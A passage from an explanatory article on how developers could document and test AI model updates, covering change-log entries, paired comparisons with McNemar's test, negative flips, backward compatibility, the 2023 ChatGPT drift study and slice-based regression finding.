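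Under this proposal, a company that summarises contracts could check the log's entry on summarisation before changing models. According to an AI-generated article on gentic.news, laboratories would need a common list of tasks and a consistent way to measure performance on them, and a log covering thousands of tasks would be unusable.

Chance can also make a task appear to have changed. If a laboratory tests 200 tasks and flags any difference that would arise by chance 5 percent of the time, about ten tasks would appear to have improved or become worse even if the update changed nothing. The laboratory would have to retest the flagged tasks on new examples before publishing them as real changes. A fixed list of tasks also misses losses on tasks that nobody thought to include. Model ChangeLists, a research format, is meant to narrow this gap by searching for affected groups of inputs.

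### Reasons for brevity

One good reason for developers to keep entries short is commercial secrecy, since a full account of an update could help competitors copy the training method. But a developer can publish how the old and new versions performed on a task without explaining how it trained either of them. Competitors with access to both versions can run such tests anyway, so withholding the results mainly hurts small customers who can't afford to run them. Wan and colleagues gave IBM 95 out of 100 and Writer 72, although Writer does not release its weights. They attribute most of the variation between companies to the companies' own choices. But IBM and Writer sell mainly to businesses, which have more use for this information than most users of consumer chat apps.

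The risk of misuse is a stronger reason to leave entries out, but it applies to fewer of them. If a developer announced that a new version no longer refused certain dangerous requests, attackers would learn which requests to try. Software companies often fix a security flaw before publishing the details, and an AI developer could do the same. It can also describe a safeguard in general terms. Anthropic and Google have cited security as a reason for withholding other information, yet Wan and colleagues found that both disclose how they protect their weights from theft. Security concerns don't justify omitting that a model got worse at translation or at recognizing photographs.

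The hardest objection to answer is that many changes are too diffuse to describe. Retraining can alter almost every answer slightly, and a short entry cannot list every difference. OpenAI wrote in March 2026 that tone and conversational flow involve "nuanced problems that don't always show up in benchmarks". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the previous month's update to GPT-5.2 Instant "not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). But developers can misjudge how much a change will matter. After the GPT-4o update of April 2025, OpenAI admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. A developer that cannot describe every difference can still publish the results that persuaded it to release the update and state what it did not test.

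Companies may also not want to publicize their failures. A list of regressions gives critics and competitors something to quote, and a developer may look worse than its rivals if it publishes one and they don't. A shared format would reduce this disadvantage. Some laws now require developers to document updates, but Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that legislation and voluntary commitments increasingly focus on private disclosure. Regulators may then receive information that customers never see.

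### A sample entry

The dog-app company could publish the following entry when it replaces breeds-14 with breeds-15. The company, the update and all the numbers are invented. The entry reveals very little about how the company trains its models, but a user with a collection of old family photographs would know from it to stay on breeds-14.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Version | breeds-15, replacing breeds-14 |
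| Dates | 5 percent of users from 4 May, everyone from 11 May |
| Layer changed | Weights, through further training on 18,000 colour photographs of huskies and malamutes |
| Unchanged | Image size, serving software and app code |
| Reason | Users complained that the app confused huskies with malamutes |
| Overall result | 4,650 of 5,000 photographs correct on test set 6 (93 percent), up from 4,550 (91 percent) |
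| Result on the intended improvement | 176 of 200 huskies and malamutes correct (88 percent), up from 142 (71 percent) |
| Known regression | 456 of 600 black-and-white photographs correct (76 percent), down from 498 (83 percent) |
| Subgroup result | 362 of 400 photographs from Spanish-speaking users correct, compared with 360 before, a difference small enough to be chance |
| Not tested | Puppies, because test set 6 has none |
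| Way back | Users can select breeds-14 in the app's settings until 31 August |

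## Comparing two versions on the same test cases

In the invented entry for breeds-15, the dog app now identifies 4,650 of 5,000 test photographs correctly, 100 more than before. That gain is a net figure, so the new version could have corrected 100 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected 400 and made 300 new ones. To find out, the company has to run both versions on the same photographs and compare the results one photograph at a time.

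### The paired table

Suppose the company tests an old and a new version on 1,000 photographs and gets these results:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 770 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 110 |

The old version is right on 770 + 50 = 820 photographs, or 82 percent, and the new one on 770 + 70 = 840, or 84 percent. The 50 photographs that only the old version got right are negative flips, and the 70 that only the new version got right are positive flips. If N is the number of cases, b the number of negative flips and c the number of positive flips, then:

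accuracy change = (c − b) ÷ N = (70 − 50) ÷ 1,000 = 2 percentage points

negative flip rate = b ÷ N = 50 ÷ 1,000 = 5 percent

Nobody can reconstruct the table from the two averages. Accuracies of 82 and 84 percent on 1,000 photographs are compatible with any number of negative flips from 0 to 160, so the company has to save the result for every photograph.

Negative flips appear even when a developer trains the same model twice. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two image classifiers that had the same design and training data but started from different random weights. Both were right on 78.3 percent of the test images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, but they differed on 10.4 percent. If each was right on half of those images, replacing one classifier with the other would cause 5.2 percent negative flips and no change in accuracy.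 Even replacing AlexNet, an early and much weaker classifier, with one of these models produced about 3 percent negative flips.

### McNemar's test

The 2-point gain could be luck, since another 1,000 photographs might have favoured the old version. The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for this situation in 1947. It ignores the 880 photographs on which both versions were right or both were wrong, because they carry no information about which version is better. If the two versions were equally accurate, each of the other 120 would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a coin. The test measures how far the split is from even:

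(b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (50 − 70)² ÷ (50 + 70) = 400 ÷ 120 = 3.33

If the two versions are equally accurate, this number exceeds 3.84, the usual threshold, about 5 percent of the time. At 3.33, the company lacks strong evidence that the new version is better, but it also hasn't shown that the two are equally good. If it tested 2,000 photographs and found the same proportions, the result would double to 6.67 and exceed the threshold. The larger test would make the company more certain about average accuracy, but the negative flip rate would still be 5 percent, so users would encounter the new errors just as often.

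Comparing case by case also makes the test more sensitive. The standard error of the difference is 1.1 points when the results are paired, but it would be about 1.7 if the company treated the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of photographs. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) calculate in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that, for typical language models, ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by a factor of about 2.2, so testers can mistake a real loss of accuracy for chance.

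Kübler and colleagues at Amazon use a one-sided version of McNemar's test, which detects only losses, because they want to catch damage from changes that make a model cheaper to run, such as quantization. They calculate negative flips as a share of all flips, b ÷ (b + c), and then the probability of a share at least that high if the true share were one half. In the dog example the share is 50 out of 120, or 42 percent, so there is no sign of an average loss.

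Researchers tested compressed versions of several open models on up to 25,282 questions from six benchmarks. When they stored part of a small Llama model's working memory at lower precision, its accuracy fell by 0.79 points. Chance alone would produce a loss that large about twice in 100,000 comparisons. They also flagged a 0.29-point loss in a larger Llama model, but the evidence for it is weaker. They combined the benchmark results in three ways and flagged a model if any of the three put the probability of such a loss arising by chance below 5 percent. The lowest probability for this model was 2.5 percent, so it would not have been flagged if they had tightened the threshold to account for running three tests.

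### Backward compatibility

Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs that depend on the software still work with it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to people who work with an AI system. In the paper's example, a doctor uses a system that predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98 percent but introduces errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may make wrong decisions about some of them.

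Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. Accepting correct advice earned 4 cents, and accepting wrong advice cost 16. Workers could also ask for the true answer, which earned nothing. Marvin was right 80 percent of the time, so a worker who always accepted its advice would earn nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

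Halfway through the 150 rounds, some workers received an update that raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. Workers did better if the update only removed errors. If it also introduced errors on new kinds of object, they did worse than workers whose Marvin had never changed, because they had to learn its weaknesses again. The game had simple error patterns and a heavy penalty for mistakes, and the same update might have helped if the penalty had been lighter. The result shows that a more accurate model can make a team perform worse, but not how often this happens at work.

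Software can depend on an old version in the same way. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) describes a finance department that uses a text-recognition model to read receipts. The department keeps a list of fake company names, such as "G00gle llc." with zeros in place of the letter o. If a more accurate model starts reading those zeros as letters, the fake name becomes "Google llc.", which isn't on the list, and the receipt passes.

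Srivastava and colleagues measure compatibility with two scores. The first is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the dog example, this is 770 ÷ 820, or 94 percent. The second is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made, which is 110 ÷ 160, or 69 percent. The other 31 percent of errors are new to users. A very accurate new version can do well on the first score even if nearly all of its few errors are new, so Srivastava and colleagues recommend reporting both.

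### Comparing generated text

A summary or a letter usually has no single right answer, so testers can instead score each output and subtract the old version's score from the new version's on the same case. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024) does this for summaries of conversations, using a score based on how many words a summary shares with one that a person wrote. After an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, the average score rose slightly, from 32.06 to 32.28, but 49 percent of the summaries scored lower than before. Two versions that write equally well in different words would produce a similar percentage, so *MUSCLE* also reports the average size of the gains and losses.

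Word overlap is a poor measure of whether a summary is accurate, so testers often have another language model grade the outputs. The grader then needs its own version record, because if its provider updates it between the two tests, the scores can change even though the tested model hasn't. Testers can avoid this by using one snapshot of the grader to grade old and new outputs together, without labeling which version wrote which. They also need people to check a sample of the grades.

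A language model may also answer the same question differently each time. Suppose the old version answers a question correctly in 90 percent of runs and the new version in 60 percent. A tester who runs each version once has a 36 percent chance of seeing a negative flip, a 6 percent chance of seeing a positive flip and a 58 percent chance of seeing no difference. Ten runs of each version give a much better estimate of the drop in accuracy on that question, but they still count as one case because they provide no information about other questions.

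Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test for scores that are not simply right or wrong. The tester randomly swaps the old and new scores within each case, repeats this many times, and counts how often the shuffled scores drop as much as the real ones did.

Some answers will change even without an update. Testers can measure how many, known as the noise floor, by running the unchanged version twice. When Kübler and colleagues turned off random sampling in a small Llama model and repeated the same command, 1.3 percent of the results still flipped between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the serving set-up raised this to between 2.4 and 2.8 percent. Rounding differences cause these flips. Average accuracy hardly moved because the flips go in both directions. With a noise floor of 2.4 percent, the dog-app company could expect about 24 flips in 1,000 photographs without any update,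 about 12 of them negative, so it could not attribute all 50 to the new version.

The noise floor is much higher for open-ended conversation. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) ran the same chat requests through an unchanged model in different batches and found that 11 to 21 percent of the responses differed in substance. A tester who finds that 15 percent of chat responses differ after an update may therefore have measured only noise.

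### Training a new version to make fewer new errors

Ordinary training penalises a model for its errors without regard to what the previous version got right. Bansal and colleagues add a second penalty for errors on cases that the old version handled correctly:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty for new errors

The developer chooses λ (lambda), which sets how much the new errors matter. In tests on predicting reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, Bansal and colleagues could make updates somewhat more compatible with little loss of accuracy. Increasing compatibility further reduced accuracy more.

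Yan and colleagues define positive-congruent training as any method that tries to reduce both the error rate and negative flips. They first tried giving extra weight to images that the old model had classified correctly, much as Bansal and colleagues do. This reduced negative flips only from 6.44 to 5.72 percent on ImageNet and increased them on a collection of wildlife photographs.

They had more success with distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an old one's outputs. Simple imitation also teaches the new model the old one's mistakes. Their version, focal distillation, gives imitation six times as much weight on images the old model got right. When they trained the same design twice, focal distillation cut negative flips from 6.44 to 2.35 percent, while the error rate rose only from 30.29 to 30.47 percent.

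Focal distillation sacrificed more accuracy when the new model was a real improvement. Replacing a small classifier with a larger one reduced the error rate by 4.4 points without focal distillation and by 3.7 points with it, but focal distillation cut negative flips from 4.9 to 2.9 percent. Averaging the outputs of 16 separately trained models reduced flips further without increasing errors, but it needs about 16 times the computing power, and both the old and the new system have to be built this way.

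MUSCLE adapts distillation to language models. Companies often train a small add-on to a general model, called an adapter, for each task. When the general model changes, they have to retrain the adapters. MUSCLE starts with the new adapter and trains it further, choosing which version to match at each token (a word or part of a word). If the model being trained predicts the correct next token, it learns to match the ordinary new version. Otherwise, it learns to match the old version.

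On a multiple-choice test of everyday understanding, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 raised accuracy by only 0.17 points and caused negative flips on 10.3 percent of questions. MUSCLE reduced the flips to 6.1 percent, a cut of about 40 percent and the best result in the study. It also raised accuracy from 72.9 to 79.5 percent. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest that the adapter combined knowledge from both versions. Errors fell by about a quarter, so greater accuracy probably explains only part of the drop in flips.

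The old version isn't always worth imitating. Microsoft's Phi 1 solved 3.4 percent of a set of school math problems, and Phi 1.5 solved 30 percent. With MUSCLE, Phi 1.5's score fell to 27 percent and negative flips barely changed. The method also requires an extra round of training for every task, and Echterhoff and colleagues warn that it could pass on the old version's biases, though they did not test for this.

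### Labelling only the disagreements

Filling in the paired table requires knowing the right answers. This is expensive when a company wants to test an update on its users' real requests, because people have to label them. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) proposes a method called DISCERN that needs fewer labels. The company runs both versions on incoming requests but keeps serving the old version's answers. If the two versions give the same answer to a request, they are either both right or both wrong, so a label would add nothing to the comparison.

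Accuracy therefore cannot fall by more than the share of requests on which the versions disagree. Suppose the company will accept a loss of less than 1 percentage point. If it can show that the versions disagree on less than 1 percent of requests, it can approve the update without labelling anything, and negative flips must also be below 1 percent. In the dog example, the versions disagree on at least 12 percent of photographs, so the company would need labels.

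DISCERN then labels a random sample of the disagreements and weights the results to represent all of them. If it labels a quarter of them, each labeled case counts four times. A judge model can be used to make some disagreements more likely to be labeled, as long as every one has some minimum chance. A bad judge then wastes labels but does not invalidate the result. The company must not choose cases because users complained about them, since that would bias the sample towards failures.

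The method also lets the company check the results continuously and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Doing this with McNemar's test would increase the risk of a false result, because its 5 percent threshold assumes a single look at the data.

Balachandran tested DISCERN on hundreds of pairs of models for which the right answers were known. With a tolerance of 1 point, 56 percent of the tests on harmless updates needed no labels. When the two versions disagreed too often for this, tests on harmless updates needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for labelling every request as it arrived. In the main set of tests, DISCERN caught 651 of 660 losses of 2 points or more and raised no false alarms.

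Most of these updates were to small classifiers, and the largest language model had 1.4 billion parameters and was used for classification. The guarantees don't cover open-ended text that a person or model has to judge, where two versions rarely produce identical answers. They also assume that the mix of requests stays the same, though restarting the test at intervals reduces errors when it changes. Each approval permits a small loss, so ten approved updates in a row could together lose almost ten points.

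An approval based on labels limits only the average loss. The update in the dog example could pass because accuracy rose, despite its 5 percent negative flips. Usama and Qadir found this pattern when they trained a language model on medical questions. Its accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 points, but 7.7 percent of its answers on those subjects switched between right and wrong. They propose that the developer declare an area before training and that tests check for changes outside it.

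### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

The best-known comparison of two versions of a language model appeared in July 2023, when many users believed GPT-4 was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested OpenAI's March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Because the snapshots were fixed, the study could not show when between March and June a change occurred. *ChatLog* (2023) instead put the same questions to ChatGPT every month and every day.

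In the first version of the study, Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime and told them to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6 to 2.4 percent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4 to 86.8 percent. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June snapshot skipped the reasoning and just answered "No".

They also gave the models 50 easy programming problems and sent each answer directly to a website that runs and tests code. The share of GPT-4's answers that passed fell from 52 to 10 percent. Of 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer, GPT-4 answered 5 percent in June, down from 21 percent. Both models improved by about 2 points on visual puzzles.

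Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider, but Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the study measured changes in behaviour, not a loss of capability. All 500 numbers in its test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100 percent. They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March GPT-4 almost always called a number prime, and the June one almost always called it composite. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction. In most cases the models did not check the possible divisors, even when they listed them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four snapshots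 were equally bad at the task and that only their usual guess had changed.

They objected that nobody had checked whether the code in the programming test was correct. The June GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code. These display the code neatly in a chat window but stop it from running if a program tries to run the whole answer.

Chen and colleagues revised the study in October 2023, adding composite numbers. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 percent in March to 51.1 percent, a large drop, though smaller than in the original version. The March score is hard to reconcile with a model that almost always answers "prime". The choice of composites may explain the difference, because Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded any number with a factor below 30, which removed easy cases such as even numbers.

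The programming result reversed once Chen and colleagues removed the text around the code, with GPT-4 scoring 52 percent in March and 70 percent in June. This supports the critics' argument about ability, but most of the answers would still have failed for a company whose software ran them directly. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a change in behaviour can hurt users as much as a loss of capability, because existing prompts and programs may stop working.

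The revised study added tests that the critics' objections do not cover. On questions from the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.4 percent and 12.2 percent of its answers changed, so the negative flip rate was between 4.2 and 8.2 percent. Chen and colleagues also measured a noise floor for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Two runs of the March snapshot disagreed on 2.8 percent of answers and two runs of the June snapshot on 7.0 percent, while 27 percent of answers changed between March and June, which is more than noise alone can explain.

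A sound test would have included both primes and composites from the start, including some composites with no small factors, and reported results for each separately. It would have scored the code both as the model delivered it and with the formatting removed, because the first score matters for existing programs and the second is closer to measuring ability. It would also have tried several wordings of each prompt. In slides from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor list sensitivity to the prompt as one of three hard problems in evaluating language models, along with whether a test measures what it claims to measure and whether the model saw the questions in training. Chen and colleagues tried to avoid the last of these in the programming test by choosing recent problems.

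The test also needed a noise floor for each task and a paired table for each comparison. On 50 programming problems, a rise from 52 to 70 percent means 35 correct answers instead of 26. That gain is statistically significant under McNemar's test only if the June snapshot failed at most six of the problems the March snapshot solved.

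## Finding the groups and kinds of input an update makes worse

A paired table shows how many answers an update broke, but not what those answers have in common. For example, they might all be about black-and-white photographs.

In *Model ChangeLists* (2024), Eyuboglu, Goel and colleagues looked for such patterns in six updates to commercial AI services between 2020 and 2022. They proposed that providers publish a ChangeList with each update, a searchable list of the groups of inputs on which the new version does better or worse. Microsoft's notice for one of these updates mentioned only "general performance and AI quality improvements".

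### Average shift and inconsistency

Eyuboglu and colleagues first measured each update as a whole. For every test case they subtracted the new version's error from the old version's. With right-or-wrong answers, the difference D is 1 if the update corrected the answer, −1 if it broke the answer and 0 otherwise. Then:

average shift (μ) = mean of D

inconsistency (σ) = standard deviation of D

σ² = share of cases that flipped − μ²

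In the dog example, 70 of 1,000 photographs improved and 50 got worse, so the average shift μ is 0.02 and the inconsistency σ is the square root of 0.12 − 0.0004, or about 0.35. An update that corrected 20 photographs and broke none would have the same average shift but an inconsistency of only 0.14. When inconsistency is high, the average may not apply to a particular user.

Three of the updates were to image taggers, which list the objects in a picture. Eyuboglu and colleagues checked their answers on about 1.58 million pairs of a photograph and an object category. The other three were to language models, which answered 4,470 questions and got partial credit for sharing words with a reference answer. All changes in this table are in percentage points:

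| Service | Average change | Most improved slice | Most worsened slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Computer Vision | +1.2 | Street name signs, +55 | Bathrooms with a visible toilet, −39 |
| Google Cloud Vision | +0.7 | Motorcycle wheels, +86 | Beds in hotel rooms, −67 |
| EveryPixel | −0.5 | Cats near windows and doors, +92 | Sinks near cats, −16 |
| OpenAI Text Davinci (GPT-3) | +3.8 | Geography, +15 | Basketball, −5 |
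| Cohere XLarge | +2.3 | Baseball, +12 | Geography, −4 |
| AI21 Jurassic-1 Grande | +5.9 | "Who" questions, +18 | Medicine, −2 |

OpenAI's update improved 21.2 percent of the answers and worsened 14 percent. The score counts shared words, so some of these changes are probably only differences in phrasing.

### Two routes to a slice

A company can choose in advance which groups to check and compare the old and new versions on each. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI*, a survey by Godfrey, Golab and colleagues (2025), gives the example of a model that approves loans. The model is correct for 81 percent of the 16 applicants, but for only half of the men aged 30 to 50. The applicants are divided into two sexes, three age bands and three ethnic groups, which alone and in combination define 47 groups, or slices. Only ten slices contain at least four people.

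Photographs and essays don't come labeled by age or ethnicity, so someone has to add the labels, and people only label features they have thought of. Godfrey and colleagues list language models as an open problem because it isn't clear which attributes to use for the many kinds of text these models produce. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that there is also no reliable shortcut for finding the answers that an update will make worse.

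Alternatively, an algorithm can propose the groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues adapted one called Domino, which converts each image into a list of numbers so that similar images get similar numbers. It then groups images that are similar in content and in how the two versions performed on them. If developers give more weight to performance, the groups explain more of the change, but the images in each group have less in common. Domino also suggests a short description of each group.

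A person then edits the description and checks how well it fits. Precision is the share of images in the slice that match the description, and it can be estimated by labelling a random sample of the slice. Recall is the share of all matching images that are in the slice. It is harder to estimate because matching images outside the slice may be rare among a huge number of others. Eyuboglu and colleagues used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a phrase, to find likely candidates for labelling, then weighted the results to correct for this selection. If the description fits badly, a small classifier trained on the labels can redraw the slice.

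In the last stage, the developer publishes the slices on a web page, where users can search them by words or by image. Users can also upload their own data and add slices that matter to them.

### What the ChangeLists showed

Eyuboglu and colleagues identified 113 slices for the three image taggers. They found 63 statistically significant drops in accuracy, and 52 drops were larger than 5 points. After Google's update, accuracy at tagging people fell by 17.7 points in black-and-white photographs, 20.8 points in photographs of people skiing or snowboarding, and 40.9 points in photographs of people playing baseball. The drop on black-and-white photographs matters to newspapers that use the service to search their archives.

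The paper's abstract describes all 63 as cases where an update improved performance overall but hurt a slice. That can't be true of EveryPixel's drops, because its average also fell slightly. The researchers counted 11 drops on the language models, but none was statistically significant. The basketball slice had only 57 questions.

The most alarming result, a fall of more than 60 points on stop signs, is one of the less certain. The slice had 95 percent precision but only 63 percent recall, so it missed more than a third of the stop-sign pictures. Domino groups images partly by performance, so the missing pictures may be ones that the tagger still got right. Some of the largest swings could also come from changes in the words a tagger uses. The taggers use thousands of labels, which the researchers translated into the test set's 1,203 categories, ignoring any label with no match. If an update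 made a tagger use a different word for "bed", its measured accuracy on beds could fall sharply even though it still recognised them. A customer's software that searches for the old word would also miss those beds.

The slices explained only 5.3 percent of the inconsistency in Microsoft's update, 12.4 percent in Google's and 16.7 percent in EveryPixel's. Users therefore can't assume that an update works as well as before on their kind of photograph just because it isn't among the slices that got worse.

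Eyuboglu and colleagues also interviewed eight practitioners, five who built models for others and three who used them. All five builders said they usually notified users of updates, though two said some changes went out without notice. One said paying customers might get more detailed measurements under a confidentiality agreement. Users complained of vague notices, and one admitted their project had no test set of its own.

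All eight interviewees said a ChangeList could persuade them to stay on an old version, but some doubted that a provider would keep that version running. The researchers operated the prototype during the interviews, so the answers show interest in ChangeLists but don't establish whether practitioners could build or interpret one on their own.

### Misleading descriptions

People can easily draw the wrong conclusion from a discovered slice. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed slices to 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each slice contained pictures of one kind of object, such as a giraffe, that a model often failed to detect. The students described the group they thought the model did badly on, and the researchers tested each description on other pictures that matched it. A description counted as correct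 if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 points lower than its accuracy on that kind of object in general.

Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching pictures to test, 51 percent were correct. Those based on slices from Domino were correct 73 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for slices from another algorithm, PlaneSpot, and 35 percent when students saw a random selection of the model's errors. Domino clearly helped, but more than a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were wrong.

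Descriptions of slices that looked consistent were no more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched the student's description, 60 percent of descriptions were correct, compared with 61 percent for all slices from the two algorithms. Johnson and colleagues suggest this is because the algorithms look for errors, so they may collect the few giraffes behind fences that the model missed and leave out the many it detected. Three students saw each slice, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the slices.

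The study tested one model's errors rather than the effects of an update, and the students could not check their ideas against more pictures. The precision and recall checks in *Model ChangeLists* address part of the problem. A company should still treat a discovered slice as a hypothesis and test it by running both versions of the model on new photographs that match the description.

### Small groups and many tests

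Suppose 60 of the dog app's test photographs come from speakers of one language. After an update, eight of them go from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, so accuracy falls by 6 ÷ 60, or 10 points. With so few flips the usual McNemar formula is only a rough approximation, but the company can calculate the probability exactly. As in McNemar's test, each of the ten flips counts as a coin toss, and the chance of eight or more losses is:

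(45 + 10 + 1) ÷ 1,024 = 0.055

Of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten flips, 45 have eight losses, 10 have nine and 1 has ten. Doubling their combined probability to allow for equally lopsided gains gives p = 0.11, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 600 photographs and the same proportions, there would be 80 losses and 20 gains, and p would be about one in a billion.

The update may have made the model worse for the smaller group even though the result there isn't statistically significant. The approximate 95 percent confidence interval for that group runs from a loss of 20 points to no loss. With 600 photographs, the interval runs from a loss of 7 points to a loss of 13. A change log would be more informative if it gave the smaller group's interval instead of reporting "no significant change".

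Testing many slices increases the risk of false alarms. At a 5 percent false-alarm rate, 100 slices would produce about five false alarms even if the update changed nothing, and the chance of at least one is 99.4 percent if the slices are independent. The Bonferroni correction, which Eyuboglu and colleagues used, divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to 0.0005 here. Ten flips in the group of 60 could then never trigger an alarm, because even ten losses and no gains would give p = 0.002. The result for the group of 600 would still easily meet the threshold.

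The Holm–Bonferroni method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 100, the next smallest with 0.05 ÷ 99 and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, also less strict, limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices it flags, which suits a company that will retest every flagged slice anyway. No correction can replace missing data, but a company can collect more photographs for groups it has named in advance than their share of users would suggest.

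### Evidence from faces, surgery and language

Some updates have greatly reduced the errors that affect a particular group. In 2017, the Gender Shades audit tested services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++ that classify a person's gender from a photograph, and found the highest error rates for darker-skinned women. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, and overall error rates by 5.7 to 8.3 points. The gap in error rates between Microsoft's best- and worst-served groups shrank from 20.8 points to 1.5, and IBM's from 34.4 to 16.7.

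In the second audit, systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 percent of darker-skinned women, respectively. This suggests that public criticism prompted the other companies to fix theirs, but without earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, nobody can tell how fast those two were improving. Both audits used the same photographs, so the other companies' gains may have been smaller on different ones.

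In medicine, researchers use the term fairness drift for changes over time in how well a model works for one group compared with another. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied it in about 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on 2013 cases to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. They left one copy of each model unchanged until 2023 and adjusted another whenever its predicted risks stopped matching the overall outcomes.

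The effects differed by model. The readmission model's accuracy gap between women and men grew over time, and the updates brought it back to about its original size. The pneumonia model became less accurate for everyone, but especially for Black patients. Updates improved its accuracy for both Black and White patients without closing the gap between them.

A change in the gap between groups can also be misleading. Without updates, the pneumonia model's predicted risks became less reliable for men but stayed about as reliable for women, which narrowed the gap. Updates helped men more than women, so the gap was larger than in the model without updates. A developer therefore needs to report each group's own change as well as the difference between groups. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* argues for setting a minimum acceptable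 performance for every group instead of pursuing equal scores whatever the consequences.

Retraining doesn't always help the groups with the largest errors. In *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, retraining a model that predicts prolonged opioid use improved its overall performance, but disparities remained for high-risk groups such as patients previously exposed to opioids.

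*M-GATE* (2026) found that newer language models had narrowed the translation gap between widely used languages and those with little training text. Average scores for languages with little training text rose from 0.33 to 0.51. *The Dialect Tax* (2026) compared seven tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces for a model, on five varieties of English. Their ranking of the dialects did not change significantly with release date, and signs of a smaller gap for three dialects disappeared after correction for multiple tests. Seven tokenizers are too few to rule out a modest improvement. Both studies compare different models by date, so neither shows how a change to a particular system affected its users.

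Experiments that train one model further give more direct evidence. In *GRPO Beyond English* (2026), training Qwen3 models on reasoning tasks in Swahili or Telugu severely reduced their performance on English tasks, while performance in the training language held up. Training in several languages at once did not have this effect. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) reports that safety training reduced an 8-billion-parameter model's correctness and fluency more in languages with little training text than in widely used ones. A developer who checked only the language or behaviour it meant to improve would have missed both losses.

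The tests need checking in every language. According to *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025), translation errors can distort the apparent gaps between languages. If the answer key is wrong for a mistranslated question, a new model version that answers it correctly can appear to have got worse.

### When nobody knows who the users are

Davis and colleagues had data on 1.74 million operations, but their comparison by race covered only Black and White patients because other groups were too small to follow from quarter to quarter. Their data from 2014 onwards included 11,396 operations on Native American and Alaskan Native patients, or about 290 a quarter. At the overall death rate of 1 percent, that means about three deaths a quarter, far too few to judge a model that predicts deaths.

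Many developers have no demographic data. They can instead use a separate test set in which people's demographic characteristics are known. Gender Shades used photographs of members of parliament, labelled by gender and skin type, so it needed no information about the customers of the services it tested. However, skin type is not the same as race, and official portraits may be easier to classify than the pictures customers send.

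Another substitute is a proxy, such as the language setting on a user's phone. Proxies usually make differences look smaller. Suppose an update lowers the model's score by 10 points for Spanish speakers and doesn't change it for anyone else. If only 70 percent of people with phones set to Spanish speak Spanish, the company will measure a drop of 7 points and need about twice as many photographs to detect it. People who speak Spanish but keep their phones in English won't be in the measured group.

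Testers can check whether a text model handles some dialects worse than others by rewording its input, without identifying any users. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote multiple-choice questions in several varieties of English. Among questions that the models had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy on one general knowledge test was 7 to 20 points lower in Singaporean and African American English. This probably overstates the effect of dialect, because rewording questions that were all answered correctly can lower the score but not raise it. A company could run the old and new versions of a model on the same rewritten questions to see whether an update had widened the gap. But the rewritten questions may not resemble what speakers of a dialect ask.

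### Requiring every slice to pass

Once a company has chosen its slices, it needs a rule for deciding whether to release the update. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) show in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* that it is dangerous to release an update whenever no slice shows a statistically significant loss, because the less data a company has, the more easily an update passes this test.

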